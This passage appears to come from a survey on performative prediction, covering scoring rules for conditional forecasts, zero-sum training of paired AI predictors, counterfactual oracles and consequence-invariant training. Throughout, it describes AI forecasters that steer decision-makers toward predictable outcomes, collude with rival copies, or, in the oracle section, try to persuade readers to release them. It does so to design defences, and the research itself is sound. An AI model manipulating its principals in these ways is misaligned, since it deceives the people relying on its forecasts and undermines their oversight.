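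Boeken and colleagues also give a more natural example. Suppose the company launches the second product only if the forecast is at least 0.4 for the second and at most 0.4 for the first, and otherwise launches the first. An honest forecaster again has an expected penalty of 0.25. A forecaster who announces 0.4 for both products gets the company to launch the second and has an expected penalty of 0.21, even though this overstates the second product's chances by 15 percentage points. Many organizations have similar rules, which require a new option to meet some threshold before it replaces the usual one.

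The problem would disappear if the principal could see what the rejected action would have led to. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) traces it to principals who always follow the advice and observe only the outcome of what they did. A small investor who asks whether to buy a share can score the advice even after ignoring it, because the price will rise or fall whether or not the investor buys. This isn't possible when treating a patient or launching a product, so the principal has to change either how she acts or how she pays for advice.

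### Trying every action sometimes

Chen and colleagues have the principal choose at random, giving every action some chance. If the principal takes action a with probability r_a and then observes the outcome, the forecaster receives the ordinary score for that action's forecast divided by r_a. Write p_a for the forecast and q_a for the true probability of success. The expected payment is

Σ r_a × S(p_a, q_a) / r_a = Σ S(p_a, q_a),

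where the sums run over all actions. The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster expects the same payment as if the principal had tried every action and scored every forecast. Under a strictly proper rule, honesty about all of them is the only best report.

Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will neglect the rest. But if every question has some chance of being graded, and the assistant gives more weight to those that are rarely graded, the expected grade is the same as if the assistant had graded every question.

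Suppose the company launches the product with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. The quadratic penalties, after dividing by these probabilities, are:

| Forecasts for the two products | Chance of launching the first | Expected penalty for the first | Expected penalty for the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.4375 |
| 0.2 and 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.1875 | 0.5275 |

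The lie still diverts the company to the second product most of the time, but the forecaster no longer gains from it. The forecaster also has no reason to care which product the company launches, so this method addresses both misreporting and steering, provided that forecast-invariance holds.

Both parts of the method are necessary. Chen and colleagues prove that in a market every action must have some chance of being taken. If the principal never takes an action, a trader's beliefs about it can't affect the trader's expected payment, so the trader has no incentive to report them honestly. With a single forecaster there are exceptions, but only for isolated forecasts. Randomising without dividing by the probabilities isn't enough either. Boeken and colleagues let the company that uses 0.4 as its bar pick a product by a coin toss a third of the time. Announcing 0.4 for both products still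 has a lower expected penalty (about 0.22) than honesty (about 0.24).

The drawback is that the principal must sometimes take an action she believes is worse. With a 10% chance of launching the weaker product, the company's chance of success falls from 50% to 47.5%. That might be acceptable for the company, but an intensive care unit could hardly withhold effective treatment from one patient in ten to keep its forecaster honest. Chen and colleagues note that a threat to do so may not be credible, and Hudson makes a similar objection.

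The principal can make the chance of a bad action as small as she likes, but the payments then become erratic. If the company launches the product with the worse forecast only once in a thousand times, the lie about the first product still costs the forecaster 0.09 per decision on average, but only through rare launches, each with a penalty a thousand times the usual size. If the forecaster tells the lie every time, the standard error of the average penalty takes about 25,000 decisions to fall to 0.09, compared with about 230 at a 10% chance. A human forecaster might refuse such a contract. Hudson says that training an AI system with very small probabilities requires very large amounts of data.

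The principal also has to know the probability with which she takes each action. Chen and colleagues show that she needn't commit to a decision rule in advance. She can read the final forecasts, choose any probabilities above zero, and score the forecasters accordingly, as long as they expect her to do so. But company managers who argue until someone gives in don't know these probabilities, and Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether one can estimate them without biasing the score.

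*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies the same weighted score to software agents that learn to advise a principal over many decisions. Untried actions are also a problem for forecasters that learn from data without trying to maximize a score. Boeken and colleagues prove that if forecast-invariance holds and the listener chooses every action with nonzero probability, a forecaster with enough data and a suitable model reaches the correct conditional prediction after one retraining, and further retraining doesn't change it. But if the listener stops trying an action, retraining can't correct a mistaken prediction about it. For example, a hospital that never gives ECMO to certain patients can't learn that it would now help them.

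### Paying in the listener's own currency

A listener who wants to always take the action with the best forecast can give the forecaster a stake in the result. In the product example, a forecaster who receives a dollar if the launch succeeds expects 50 cents from the first product and 25 cents from the second, so they want the company to choose the first. Boeken and colleagues call this reward the utility score. They prove in Theorem 3 that correct forecasts are among the reports with the highest expected score if forecast-invariance holds and the listener always takes the action that looks best according to the forecast.

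But other reports are also optimal. The forecaster earns the same amount by announcing 0.9 and 0.1 as by announcing 0.5 and 0.25, since the company launches the first product in both cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, therefore ask what else a principal can get the forecaster to reveal. In their setting, the forecaster recommends an action and predicts its outcome, and the principal always follows the recommendation.

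Their answer is to sell the expert shares in the project at rising prices. Each share pays a dollar for each unit of utility the principal obtains. The expert will buy shares until the next one costs more than the expert expects it to pay, so the number bought reveals how much utility the expert expects. For example, let m shares cost m²/2 in total. If the expected utility is μ, the expert's expected profit is mμ − m²/2, which is highest at m = μ, where it equals μ²/2. With success worth 1 and failure worth 0, the expert expects a profit of 0.125 from the first product and about 0.031 from the second. The expert therefore recommends the first and buys half a share, from which the company learns that the product's chance of success is 0.5.

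This scheme is closely related to the quadratic rule. Paying a dollar for success and subtracting the quadratic penalty gives exactly twice the profit from the shares. The dollar bonus makes the rule asymmetric, so Othman and Sandholm's theorem does not apply to it.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a payment rule always makes it optimal for the expert to recommend the best action, it can't strictly reward the expert for predicting anything about that action's outcome beyond its expected utility, such as the variance. Any such reward would give the expert a reason to recommend actions with predictable outcomes. In their example, the best action for a project leads to one of several equally likely outcomes, while another action always leads to a bad one. If there are ten equally likely outcomes, their version of the quadratic rule gives an honest forecast an expected score of 0.1 for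 the best action and 1 for the bad action. An expert who cared only about this score would recommend the bad action.

Chen and colleagues also study recommendations and find that this approach works for some principals who don't simply maximize expected utility. The main requirement is that a convex function can represent the principal's preferences over probability distributions. This rules out, for instance, a principal who would rather toss a coin between two actions than take either of them.

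A forecaster who is paid in utility has a strong interest in what happens, and the principal relies on that interest matching her own. If the company's managers are too cautious, the interests can match while the forecasts are false. Suppose the managers launch the first product only if its forecast is at least 0.6, and otherwise launch the second. Under the share scheme, an expert who buys less than 0.6 of a share gets the second product launched, and the highest expected profit is then about 0.031, from buying a quarter of a share. Buying 0.6 of a share gets the first product launched, for an expected profit of 0.12. The company makes the better decision because the expert has misled it. Someone who wants only good decisions might welcome this, but a manager who budgets on a 60% chance of success will see the product fail more often than expected.

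The principal must also be able to measure what she values. She can rate the outcome afterwards instead of specifying her values beforehand, but a forecaster rewarded according to her rating gains from anything that raises it. Hudson warns that the method can fail when the outcome changes what the principal wants or her ability to report it. He also notes that utility functions are often hard to specify, and that people may want the probabilities for their own sake. These difficulties are modest for a firm that cares about profit, but with a powerful AI forecaster advising on matters with many effects, they bring back the problem of specifying values that oracles were meant to avoid.

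The problem is worse when the expert has outside interests, as when a consultant's family owns a wind farm. Her stake in the company's choice may outweigh both her reward for accuracy and a small share of the profits. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), as Chen and colleagues describe it, proposes compensating such experts for whatever they lose when the principal chooses an action they like less. The method applies to events that the action itself doesn't affect, and the principal has to know what the expert stands to lose.

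Oesterheld and Conitzer add that when there are several experts, the principal shouldn't let anyone sell shares short, because a short seller profits when the project goes badly and so has a reason to give bad advice.

### Adding a small reward for accuracy

Boeken and colleagues avoid the limit on what the principal can learn by assuming that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than some gap Δ, which she knows. Utility lies between 0 and 1, and the principal pays the forecaster her utility plus Δ times a strictly proper score that also lies between 0 and 1.

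By their Theorem 4, the forecaster then leads the listener to the best action and is strictly better off giving the whole correct forecast for it. A forecaster who brings about a worse action loses more than Δ in utility and can recover at most Δ through better accuracy. Once the listener is going to take the best action, the forecaster can gain only through the accuracy score, which is highest for an honest forecast of that action's outcome.

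This is consistent with Oesterheld and Conitzer's result, because that result covers cases where two actions are almost equally good. Suppose one project always earns 0.50, while another earns 1 with probability 0.51 and nothing otherwise. The second project is better by 0.01 but much harder to predict. With a quadratic score scaled to run from 0 to 1, an honest forecaster expects an accuracy score of 1 for the safe project and about 0.75 for the risky one. If the weight on accuracy is above 0.04, the forecaster will steer the listener to the safe project. For any fixed weight, the forecaster will steer the listener to the worse project if the two are close enough in value.

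When the only outcomes are success and failure, the principal doesn't need to know the gap. An honest forecaster's expected payment for an action with success probability q is q − wq(1 − q), where w is the weight on the quadratic penalty. This payment rises with q for any weight up to 1, so the forecaster always prefers the action more likely to succeed. For the two products, whose gap is 0.25, even a weight of 3 would work. The gap matters when there are more than two possible outcomes, as with the two projects.

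A principal probably can't know the gap without already knowing a good deal about what each action would achieve. Boeken and colleagues suggest choices about a single high-risk, high-reward action, such as a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign, where the two options are unlikely to be nearly equal. If the gap may be small, the reward for accuracy is small too. With a gap of 0.01, shifting ten percentage points from one outcome to another lowers the forecaster's reward by at most about 0.0001, or a hundredth of a cent if the best outcome is worth a dollar. A forecaster won't do expensive research to find the right probabilities when the reward is that small.

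This payment also doesn't reward honesty about rejected actions. Boeken and colleagues show that when the listener always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule can strictly reward a correct forecast for the other actions. A forecaster on this contract can say anything about the second product as long as it looks worse than the first. If the factory for the first product then burns down, the company will need a forecast for the second but have no good reason to trust the one it was given.

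## Two predictors scored against each other

In the product example, a lone forecaster steers the company to the product that usually fails, because failure is easier to predict. Hudson removes the gain from doing this by having the principal ask two forecasters and reward each with its own score minus the other's. If the company switches to a more predictable product, both scores rise by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change. The principal doesn't have to take bad actions at random or reward the forecasters in utility.

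Hudson and Johannes Treutlein first described the idea in a 2023 forum post, *Conditional Prediction with Zero-Sum Training Solves Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*. The game has three steps:

1. Both forecasters announce, at the same time, what would follow from each action.
2. For each action, the principal keeps only the forecast she likes better. She then takes the action whose remaining forecast is best.
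3. Once the outcome is known, each forecaster receives an ordinary strictly proper score for the action taken, minus the other's score.

With more than two forecasters, each receives its own score minus the average of the others' scores. The principal's rule in step 2 is optimistic because she always believes the more favourable forecast.

### The two products again

Call the forecasters A and B, and suppose that they announce p_A and p_B for the product that the company launches. If its true chance of success is q, each forecaster's expected quadratic penalty is its squared error plus the entropy, q(1 − q). A's expected payment is therefore

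(p_B − q)² − (p_A − q)².

Here the rival's score cancels the entropy with only one outcome per forecast, whereas Boeken and colleagues needed at least two.

The first product succeeds with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.25. If B is honest about both, A's options include:

| A's forecasts for the two products | Product launched | A's expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25 (honest) | First | 0 |
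| 0.2 and 0.25 | First | −0.09 |
| 0.6 and 0.25 | First | −0.01 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | Second | −0.12 |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | First | 0 |

A single forecaster gained by falsely announcing 0.2 and 0.25. A now loses 0.09 by doing the same, because the company acts on B's forecast of 0.5, launches the first product and scores A's forecast of 0.2. A can still get the second product launched by announcing more than 0.5 for it, but the company then scores that exaggerated forecast. A loses nothing by announcing 0.1 for the second product, because the company doesn't launch it.

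A and B might also tell the same lie. If both announce 0.2 for the first product and 0.25 for the second, the company launches the second and each forecaster expects a payment of 0. But either can raise its forecast for the first product to 0.5. The company then launches that product, and the honest forecaster gains 0.09 from its rival's error. If both instead announce 0.6 for the second product, either can lower its forecast to 0.25. The company still launches that product because it believes the other forecaster's 0.6, and the honest forecaster gains about 0.12.

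The optimistic rule matters because, if the company believed the less favourable forecast instead, A could announce that the first product had no chance of success. The company would then launch the second product and never test the claim, and B couldn't prevent this. Caspar Oesterheld made this point in a comment on Hudson and Treutlein's post, where he compared the game to a decision market. Another difference he noted from such markets is that the principal doesn't subsidise the forecasters. A subsidy would pay them for improving on some initial forecast, so they would prefer actions for which that forecast was poor.

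### What every equilibrium guarantees

An equilibrium is a set of reports from which no forecaster can gain by changing its own report alone. Hudson's main theorem establishes that reports that are honest about every action form an equilibrium. It also establishes that in every equilibrium the principal takes the action she would choose if she knew the true probabilities, and all the forecasters are honest about that action.

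The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities for every action and cares only about its expected payment. The principal must have a consistent way to rank any two probability distributions over outcomes and to break ties. She doesn't need a utility function, and the scoring rule can be symmetric. Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result doesn't apply because it covers only a single forecaster.

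In the proof for two forecasters, either can expect a payment of at least 0 by copying the other's report. The payments sum to zero, so both must expect exactly 0 in equilibrium. Hudson then shows that any misreport that changed the principal's choice would give one of them a chance to earn more than 0, as the shared lies do in the product example.

The theorem doesn't determine the forecasts for actions that the principal rejects. Forecasters have no incentive to lie about those actions, but often none to be honest either. Hudson and Treutlein point out that such forecasts can still only be wrong up to a limit. If B's forecast for a rejected action is inaccurate enough, A can exaggerate that action's prospects until the principal takes it, and still be more accurate than B.

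In the product example, this limit is loose. A would have to announce more than 0.5 for the second product, an error of at least 0.25. Under the quadratic rule, B can therefore announce anything from 0 to 0.5 without letting A outscore it. Under the logarithmic rule, the range is about 0.08 to 0.5. The limit is tighter for close competitors. If the second product's true chance were 0.45, the quadratic rule would keep its forecast between 0.4 and 0.5. If the company's first factory burned down, it would have a fairly reliable forecast for a product that was almost as good, but not for one that was much worse.

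Hudson also gives a rule that makes honesty about every action the only equilibrium. If the forecasters disagree about any action, the principal takes one on which they disagree, which tests their forecasts. Otherwise, the principal takes the action with the best forecast. However, if A announces 0.25 for the second product and B announces 0.251, the company launches the second product even though both say the first is twice as good. Hudson acknowledges that slight errors would make this rule's choices essentially random.

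Hudson's uniqueness theorem applies to symmetric scoring rules that guarantee the best action, and strict honesty about whichever action is taken, for every consistent ranking the principal might have. Such a rule must pay each forecaster a strictly proper score minus the average of the others' scores, possibly plus an amount that depends only on the others' reports. Hudson concludes that incentives for honest conditional predictions are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them in deliberately. This follows for symmetric rules, but the previous section's asymmetric rules show that a principal who is willing to reward good outcomes has other options.

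### Averages and random choices

A principal may find it hard to ignore the less favourable forecast when two experts disagree. Hudson proves that a principal whose preferences satisfy the independence axiom can average the two forecasts instead. Under this axiom, if she prefers one distribution to another, mixing both with the same third distribution in the same proportion doesn't reverse her preference. Anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies the axiom.

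Averaging can fail with more forecasters. Suppose ten of them all announce 0 for the first product and 0.25 for the second. One forecaster can raise the average for the first product to at most 0.1 and lower the average for the second to no less than 0.225. The company launches the second product whatever that forecaster does, so the shared lie is an equilibrium. If nine of the ten could agree to be honest, they would all gain and the tenth would lose. The preprint version of Hudson's paper proves that averaging works for any number of forecasters if groups can coordinate in this way.

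The preprint also claims that the principal only needs to leave one randomly chosen forecaster out of the average now and then. That doesn't help in this example, because the average still favours the second product whichever forecaster is left out. A simpler rule that does help is to pick one forecaster at random and act on that forecaster's report alone. An honest forecaster then has a one-in-ten chance of getting the first product launched, which is enough to make honesty worthwhile.

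The principal can also randomise among actions to learn about more of them. In Chen and colleagues' method, she has to give every action some chance of being chosen, even terrible ones. Hudson shows that with the optimistic rule and zero-sum scores, the principal can randomise only among actions she finds acceptable. Suppose the company gives every product with a forecast of at least 20% some chance of being launched and never launches the rest. In any equilibrium, the forecasts for all the acceptable products are honest, and the company launches each product with the same probability as if it knew the true chances of success. It would never launch a product with a 5% chance of success. The forecast for that product may be wrong, but the company still learns that the product isn't worth trying.

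This result needs three conditions on how the principal randomises. Making an action look better must never rule it out, and making one action look worse must never rule out another. Once she has ruled an action out, its exact forecast must not affect the chances of the others. An intensive care unit could meet these conditions by randomising only among treatments that its doctors consider acceptable. The unit also doesn't have to divide the scores by the probability of choosing each treatment, so it needn't know those probabilities exactly, and a rare choice doesn't produce an enormous payment.

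### The experiments

Hudson tested the idea in a toy environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables that describe the situation. A randomly initialised neural network determines the true probability of each outcome, given the situation and the action. The principal has randomly generated preferences and chooses an action by a softmax, which gives every action some chance but favours those with higher predicted utility.

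Hudson trained other neural networks to predict the outcomes, using the logarithmic rule. He let the gradient run through the principal's choice, so that training rewarded a model for steering her to predictable actions. The first experiment compared three training objectives:

- The *baseline* rewards a single model for its own score.
- The *exact* zero-sum objective subtracts the score of a frozen copy that makes identical predictions.
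- The *dropout* objective gets two slightly different predictions from one model by randomly switching off parts of the network, and scores each against the other.

Baseline models became the most accurate about the actions the principal took. Their accuracy averaged over all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and from then on the principal's utility stopped improving. Under both zero-sum objectives, both kinds of accuracy increased and utility kept rising to a higher level. Hudson explains that the baseline manipulation reinforces itself, because the worse a model's prediction for some action is, the more the model gains by keeping the principal away from that action and the less it gains by correcting the prediction.

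The exact objective's success is almost guaranteed by the mathematics. Write D_a for the chance that the principal takes action a, and p̄_a for the frozen copy's prediction. The model maximises

Σ D_a × [S(p_a, q_a) − S(p̄_a, q_a)].

Every bracket is zero because the two predictions are identical. Changing D_a therefore has no effect on the total, and the only remaining incentive is to make each p_a more accurate. A stop-gradient on the principal's choice would give the same gradient.

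In the second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the principal. He retrained them either with one of the two zero-sum objectives, exact or dropout, or by removing the gradient through the principal's choice. The exact objective performed about as well as removing the gradient, as the formula implies. The dropout objective reduced manipulation faster and further than removing the gradient did, and led to greater accuracy and utility. These differences were statistically significant.

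Hudson speculates that dropout helps because the more accurate of the two predictions gets a better score if the principal takes the action on which they differ. That would let the model correct predictions it had been hiding. If so, the benefit comes from an incentive to influence the principal, which happens to be useful here because it exposes mistakes.

The results barely changed when Hudson used the quadratic rule, averaged the forecasts, trained the models on historical data first or let the principal choose only among actions with above-median utility. But the main experiments don't directly test the theorem about a principal who always takes the best action, because they use a softmax, which gives every action some chance of being chosen. The baseline is also unusually manipulative by design, since developers wouldn't normally run a gradient through the principal's decision. Hudson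 replies that manipulation could arise in other ways, for example if a model learns to search for the prediction with the best expected score. The experiments don't show whether zero-sum training would prevent that.

### Forecasters who know different things

This result depends largely on the assumption that both forecasters know the same things. Suppose B knows nothing about the products and announces 0.5 for both, and the company averages the forecasts. If A is honest, the averages are 0.5 and 0.375, so the company launches the first product and A expects a payment of 0. If A instead tells the single forecaster's lie and announces 0.2 and 0.25, the averages are 0.35 and 0.375. The company then launches the second product, and A expects to gain 0.0625 because B is wrong about it.

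Hudson and Treutlein give the example of two systems that predict how much a user will like a film. They are equally good except that one always predicts a rating of zero for *Pulp Fiction*. The other gains whenever the user watches *Pulp Fiction*, even if the user would enjoy another film more. The weaker system has an incentive to steer the user to a different film, but its influence may not be enough to cancel out the other's.

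Hudson spent much of the project looking for a scoring rule that would work when forecasters have private information, but in his 2024 post *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* he doubts that one exists. The principal chooses an action after hearing every forecaster's report, so her choice is evidence about what the other forecasters know. A forecaster therefore does best to predict what will happen if she chooses the action after hearing everyone, which can differ from what it currently believes the action would lead to.

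In practice, he suggests using two copies of one model, or the two dropout versions from the experiments, which also avoids training a second model. On his project page at the funding platform Manifund, *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI*, he reports that giving the forecasters different information made no difference in the toy environment. This is some evidence that small differences are harmless, but the *Pulp Fiction* problem arises only if a forecaster can learn where its rival predicts poorly, and small networks may not learn this.

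The theorem assumes that each forecaster treats the other's report as fixed, as a causal decision theorist would. A forecaster paired with a copy of itself might instead expect the copy to make the same report. It would then expect a score of 0 whatever it reported, and so would have no incentive to be honest. Hudson says that ensuring models reason causally remains an open problem.

### Collusion and outside interests

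Two forecasters who care only about their payments can't both gain by colluding, because the payments always sum to zero. But they lose nothing by it either. If A and B both announce 0.2 and 0.25, each expects a payment of 0, the same as if both were honest. The only deterrent is that either could gain 0.09 by breaking the agreement.

So if both forecasters want the second product launched for some other reason, they can bring this about without lowering either score. Zero-sum scores remove the motive to make outcomes predictable but not a forecaster's own preferences about the world, as a comment on *Safe Predictive Agents* points out. Against an honest rival, A would have to announce more than 0.5 for the second product to get it launched, and would lose at least 0.0625 in score. Copies of one model, however, would probably share any hidden preference, so using them to address unequal information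 makes collusion more likely.

Hudson and Treutlein accept that their method requires both models to learn the intended goal. One commenter replied that models couldn't collude for long during training, because training would reward whichever model broke the agreement. This seems right while the models are still being trained, but it doesn't cover what they do afterward.

The forecasters must also not gain from influencing later rounds. Zero-sum scoring helps because equally good forecasters expect a payment of 0 on every future question, so they have no reason to prefer easy ones. Hudson and Treutlein caution that having no incentive to change future questions doesn't give forecasters an incentive to leave them alone. But if one forecaster is better at some topic, it gains from anything that makes the principal ask about that topic more often.

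### Influence outside the chosen action

Conditional predictions stop a forecaster from influencing the outcome only if the forecast has no other effect on it. A commenter on Hudson's 2024 post imagined a forecaster that bribes the favourite in an election to drop out and then predicts that the opponent will win. Hudson agreed that zero-sum scores would reward this, because the rival forecaster's prediction would be wrong. But he argued that by default a predictive model can act only by making predictions.

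Forecasts can also influence outcomes when actions are described vaguely. If a diner asks how much she would enjoy each restaurant, the forecast for a restaurant may still affect what she orders there. She could list every dish at every restaurant, but comparing them all might take too long. Hudson shows that she can instead split the options in half, ask what would follow from choosing within each half, and repeat the process with the half she prefers. Twenty comparisons are enough for a million options. The forecasters stay honest because they expect a payment of 0 from every later comparison, so they gain nothing by steering her into one half. An even faster method is to ask a separate forecaster which option she will end up with, and then compare that option with all the rest.

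Listing actions doesn't help in the bank example, because no depositor controls what the others do. For such cases, Hudson suggests publishing one forecaster's single prediction and letting a rival submit a hidden forecast after seeing it. If the polling institute in the ballot example announces 0.85, the rival submits 0.745, and the institute loses 0.011. The institute does best by announcing 0.7, the only self-fulfilling prediction. But in the bank example, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all give an expected payment of 0, so the forecaster is indifferent among them, as it is under Boeken and colleagues' divergence score.

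### Is a simpler arrangement enough?

In his comments on Hudson and Treutlein's post, Oesterheld suggested another way to use two forecasters. One recommends an action and is rewarded in proportion to the principal's utility. The other predicts the outcome of that action and is scored with an ordinary proper scoring rule. Both have an incentive to be honest, even if they know different things.

Hudson objected that this requires the principal to specify her utility function. Oesterheld answered that she only has to rate the outcome that occurs, whereas in Hudson's game she has to compare whole probability distributions, which may be huge. He worried that forecasters would then look for actions whose forecasts appeal to her instead of good actions. He later granted that Hudson's method works for principals who don't maximise expected utility, but didn't think this very important.

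Oesterheld's arrangement looks better for a company that can measure its profits, since it doesn't depend on equal information. Hudson's has an advantage where a forecaster might be able to manipulate the principal's rating, because its payments depend only on which outcome occurred. But Hudson's doesn't protect the principal from misjudging an honest forecast.

### Bringing it into training

When a commenter on Hudson's 2024 post asked what a realistic training regime would look like, Hudson began with this problem of reading the forecasts, since people struggle to evaluate a distribution over even ten or so outcomes. He suggested a process like a debate, in which two other systems propose ways of grouping the outcomes. Ideally, they would settle on the fewest groups that could not be split further in a way that would change the principal's mind. These systems should probably be separate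 from the forecasters, so that explaining a forecast doesn't interfere with making it.

Pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns to predict existing text, is harder to adapt. The model's predictions can't affect text that people have already written, so there is nothing for zero-sum scoring to correct. Hudson doubts that any training on such data alone can ensure a model will behave well once its predictions have effects. If pretraining produced a model that steered outcomes, developers might be able to train that behavior out in controlled settings, as in his second experiment. He adds that this depends on the model not planning beyond the current prediction. A model that did plan ahead would be dangerous whether or not it steered outcomes through its forecasts.

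Hudson also suggests mixing decision problems into pretraining. Human decisions would cost too much, but simple AI systems could act as the principal, and older models could generate many examples. A model might learn not to manipulate these artificial principals but still manipulate people. Hudson considers that a somewhat unnatural way to generalise, but his experiments don't test it, because the principals in training and evaluation came from the same toy environment.

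## Keeping consequences out of the question and out of training

Hudson's zero-sum scores cancel what a forecaster gains by making the world more predictable, but they still depend on events that the forecasts influence. Two other proposals try to remove that dependence. The first scores a forecaster only when nobody read its forecast, so the forecast couldn't have influenced the event. The second trains a system to predict the effects of its own forecasts, without letting those effects influence the training.

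### Scoring only unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call their version of the first proposal a counterfactual oracle. They assume the worst about it: the oracle is extremely capable, and it could write some message that would persuade its readers to release it from confinement. Each question then goes as follows:

1. The oracle gives its answer. With a small probability, an automatic mechanism erases the answer before anyone reads it.
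2. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0. Only then do people read the answer.
3. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system keeps a record of it, waits for the outcome and pays the oracle according to a proper scoring rule.

Let ε be the probability of an erasure and q₀ the probability of the event if nobody reads the answer. Under the quadratic rule, the expected penalty for announcing p is

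ε[(p − q₀)² + q₀(1 − q₀)].

The announcement changes neither ε nor q₀, so the oracle can't lower the entropy term and does best by announcing q₀. The oracle would gain nothing by persuading readers to release it, because they would read its message only after it had received its reward of 0.

The scheme is weaker against a forecaster with outside interests, because most lies go unscored. Suppose a bank would suffer a run with probability 0.1 if nobody read the forecast. The newspaper's owner, who has bet against the bank, prints 0.9. If the principal scores every forecast against that 0.1 probability, the lie adds 0.64 to the expected penalty. If she erases one forecast in a hundred and scores only those, the lie adds only 0.0064. She could multiply the penalties by 100, but the scheme would then need the same rare, enormous payments that make randomised decisions unattractive.

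Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecasts, the companies earn 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If investors read a company's forecast, its profit is 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. The network was trained only on forecasts that were erased before anyone read them, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published forecasts. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, a fully trained network predicts 6, and the company then earns 7.8, whereas a forecast of 10.5 would have been self-fulfilling.

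The oracle's answers are useful only if they are properly tested when nobody reads them. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work helps only if doctors try the treatment after an erasure. The principal also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. In the traffic example, a jam has probability 0.8 without a forecast. If the radio station replaced an erased forecast with a second oracle's announcement of 0.8, the probability would fall to 0.32. An oracle that expected this would announce about 0.32, which is not the probability of a jam on a day without forecasts.

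Their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of answers its designers consider safe. This may prevent an escape, but it doesn't prevent self-fulfilling answers. Suppose the oracle is asked whether a bank will fail. If the bank fails 90% of the time when the oracle answers "yes" and survives 90% of the time when it answers "no", the answer largely determines whether the bank fails. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions whose best answer doesn't depend on whether the oracle answers.

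### An answer about the wrong world

Heitzig objects that the principal knows she will read the answer when she asks the question. If she then hears what would have happened had she never read it, the answer describes a world she isn't in. The size of the problem depends on how people react:

| Example | Probability if nobody reads a forecast | Probability after publishing that number | Self-fulfilling predictions |
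|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot measure | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Traffic jam | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| Favourite with complacent supporters | 0.9 | 0.644 | 0.777 |
| Bank with a baseline of 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.246 | 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 |

The objection matters most to people who plan around the outcome. A driver who hears that a jam is 80% likely will detour around a road that is probably clear. The founder who asks about her startup likewise needs to know what will happen after her investors read the answer.

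It matters much less for warnings. In the earlier outbreak example, a counterfactual oracle announces that an outbreak is certain, so the officials order social distancing and prevent it. The forecast didn't match what happened, but it gave the officials the number they needed to decide whether to act. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about risks in general, arguing that when we ask an oracle to identify future risks, we want its predictions to defeat themselves.

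Warnings pose a different problem because the principal has to withhold some of them to score the oracle. In the outbreak example, officials would occasionally have to let a wave of disease arrive unannounced. The same 2021 paper proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the "planning world", the model that the system uses to choose its answer. People can then read every answer, but the answer depends on the model being right about a situation that may never occur, so errors in the model could go unnoticed.

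Erasure does have an advantage over ordinary retraining, which raised the newspaper's forecasts from 0.7 to 0.9. A counterfactual oracle learns only from banks whose forecasts nobody read. If 70% of those banks suffer runs, it keeps announcing 0.7, and the risk at the other banks stays at about 0.718. This assumes that each erased forecast concerns a separate bank and that depositors don't take a missing forecast as a bad sign.

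### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want answers about the world in which people do read the forecast. Their Scientist AI design separates a predictor from a "scaffold", the ordinary code that selects which predictions to publish.

The predictor learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a broad prior and a fixed set of data. The data distinguish facts from claims, so a blog post that predicts a bank run is recorded as the fact that someone wrote the prediction. Bengio and colleagues hope that the predictor will then explain why people say things instead of imitating them and their goals.

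Training must be consequence-invariant, meaning that developers may not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what its answers bring about. This applies to the training objective, each update and the choice among saved versions of the model. If the effects of a forecast become known later, developers may add them to the data for a new training run but may not use them as a signal in the current one.

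A toy example shows what this is meant to prevent. A number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. The probability that it moves up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is self-fulfilling. A predictor whose goal was to bring the number to 20 could announce 3/4 whenever the number was below 20 and 1/4 whenever it was above. It would reach 20 in 40 steps on average, and each forecast would be exactly right, so no check on accuracy could detect the steering. The quadratic rule would even encourage the extreme forecasts, 1/4 and 3/4, which have an expected penalty of 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for 1/2.

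The formal version of consequence-invariance is a symmetry condition. If a relabelling of possible futures leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, training must treat a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. In the toy example, swapping up and down is one such relabelling. A predictor that this swap leaves unchanged must be as likely to push the number up from 10 as down from −10, so it can't draw the number to 20 from every starting point.

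Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still draw the number to 0, which the swap leaves unchanged. They require this symmetry only of the training process, because a partly trained predictor will inevitably make asymmetric errors. The protection depends on how many such symmetries a question has. The bank example has no obvious one, because depositors don't react symmetrically to high and low forecasts, so the argument doesn't directly apply to a choice between 0.1 and 0.9.

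### Forecasts as interventions

A predictor trained in this way still has to model the effects of its forecasts. Bengio and colleagues have it treat a published forecast as an intervention, an action on the world rather than evidence about it. Ordinarily, a published risk of 0.9 would suggest that the bank's accounts look bad. But if the newspaper asks what would happen *if it printed* 0.9, the predictor should revise only its prediction of what depositors will do next, not its assessment of the accounts.

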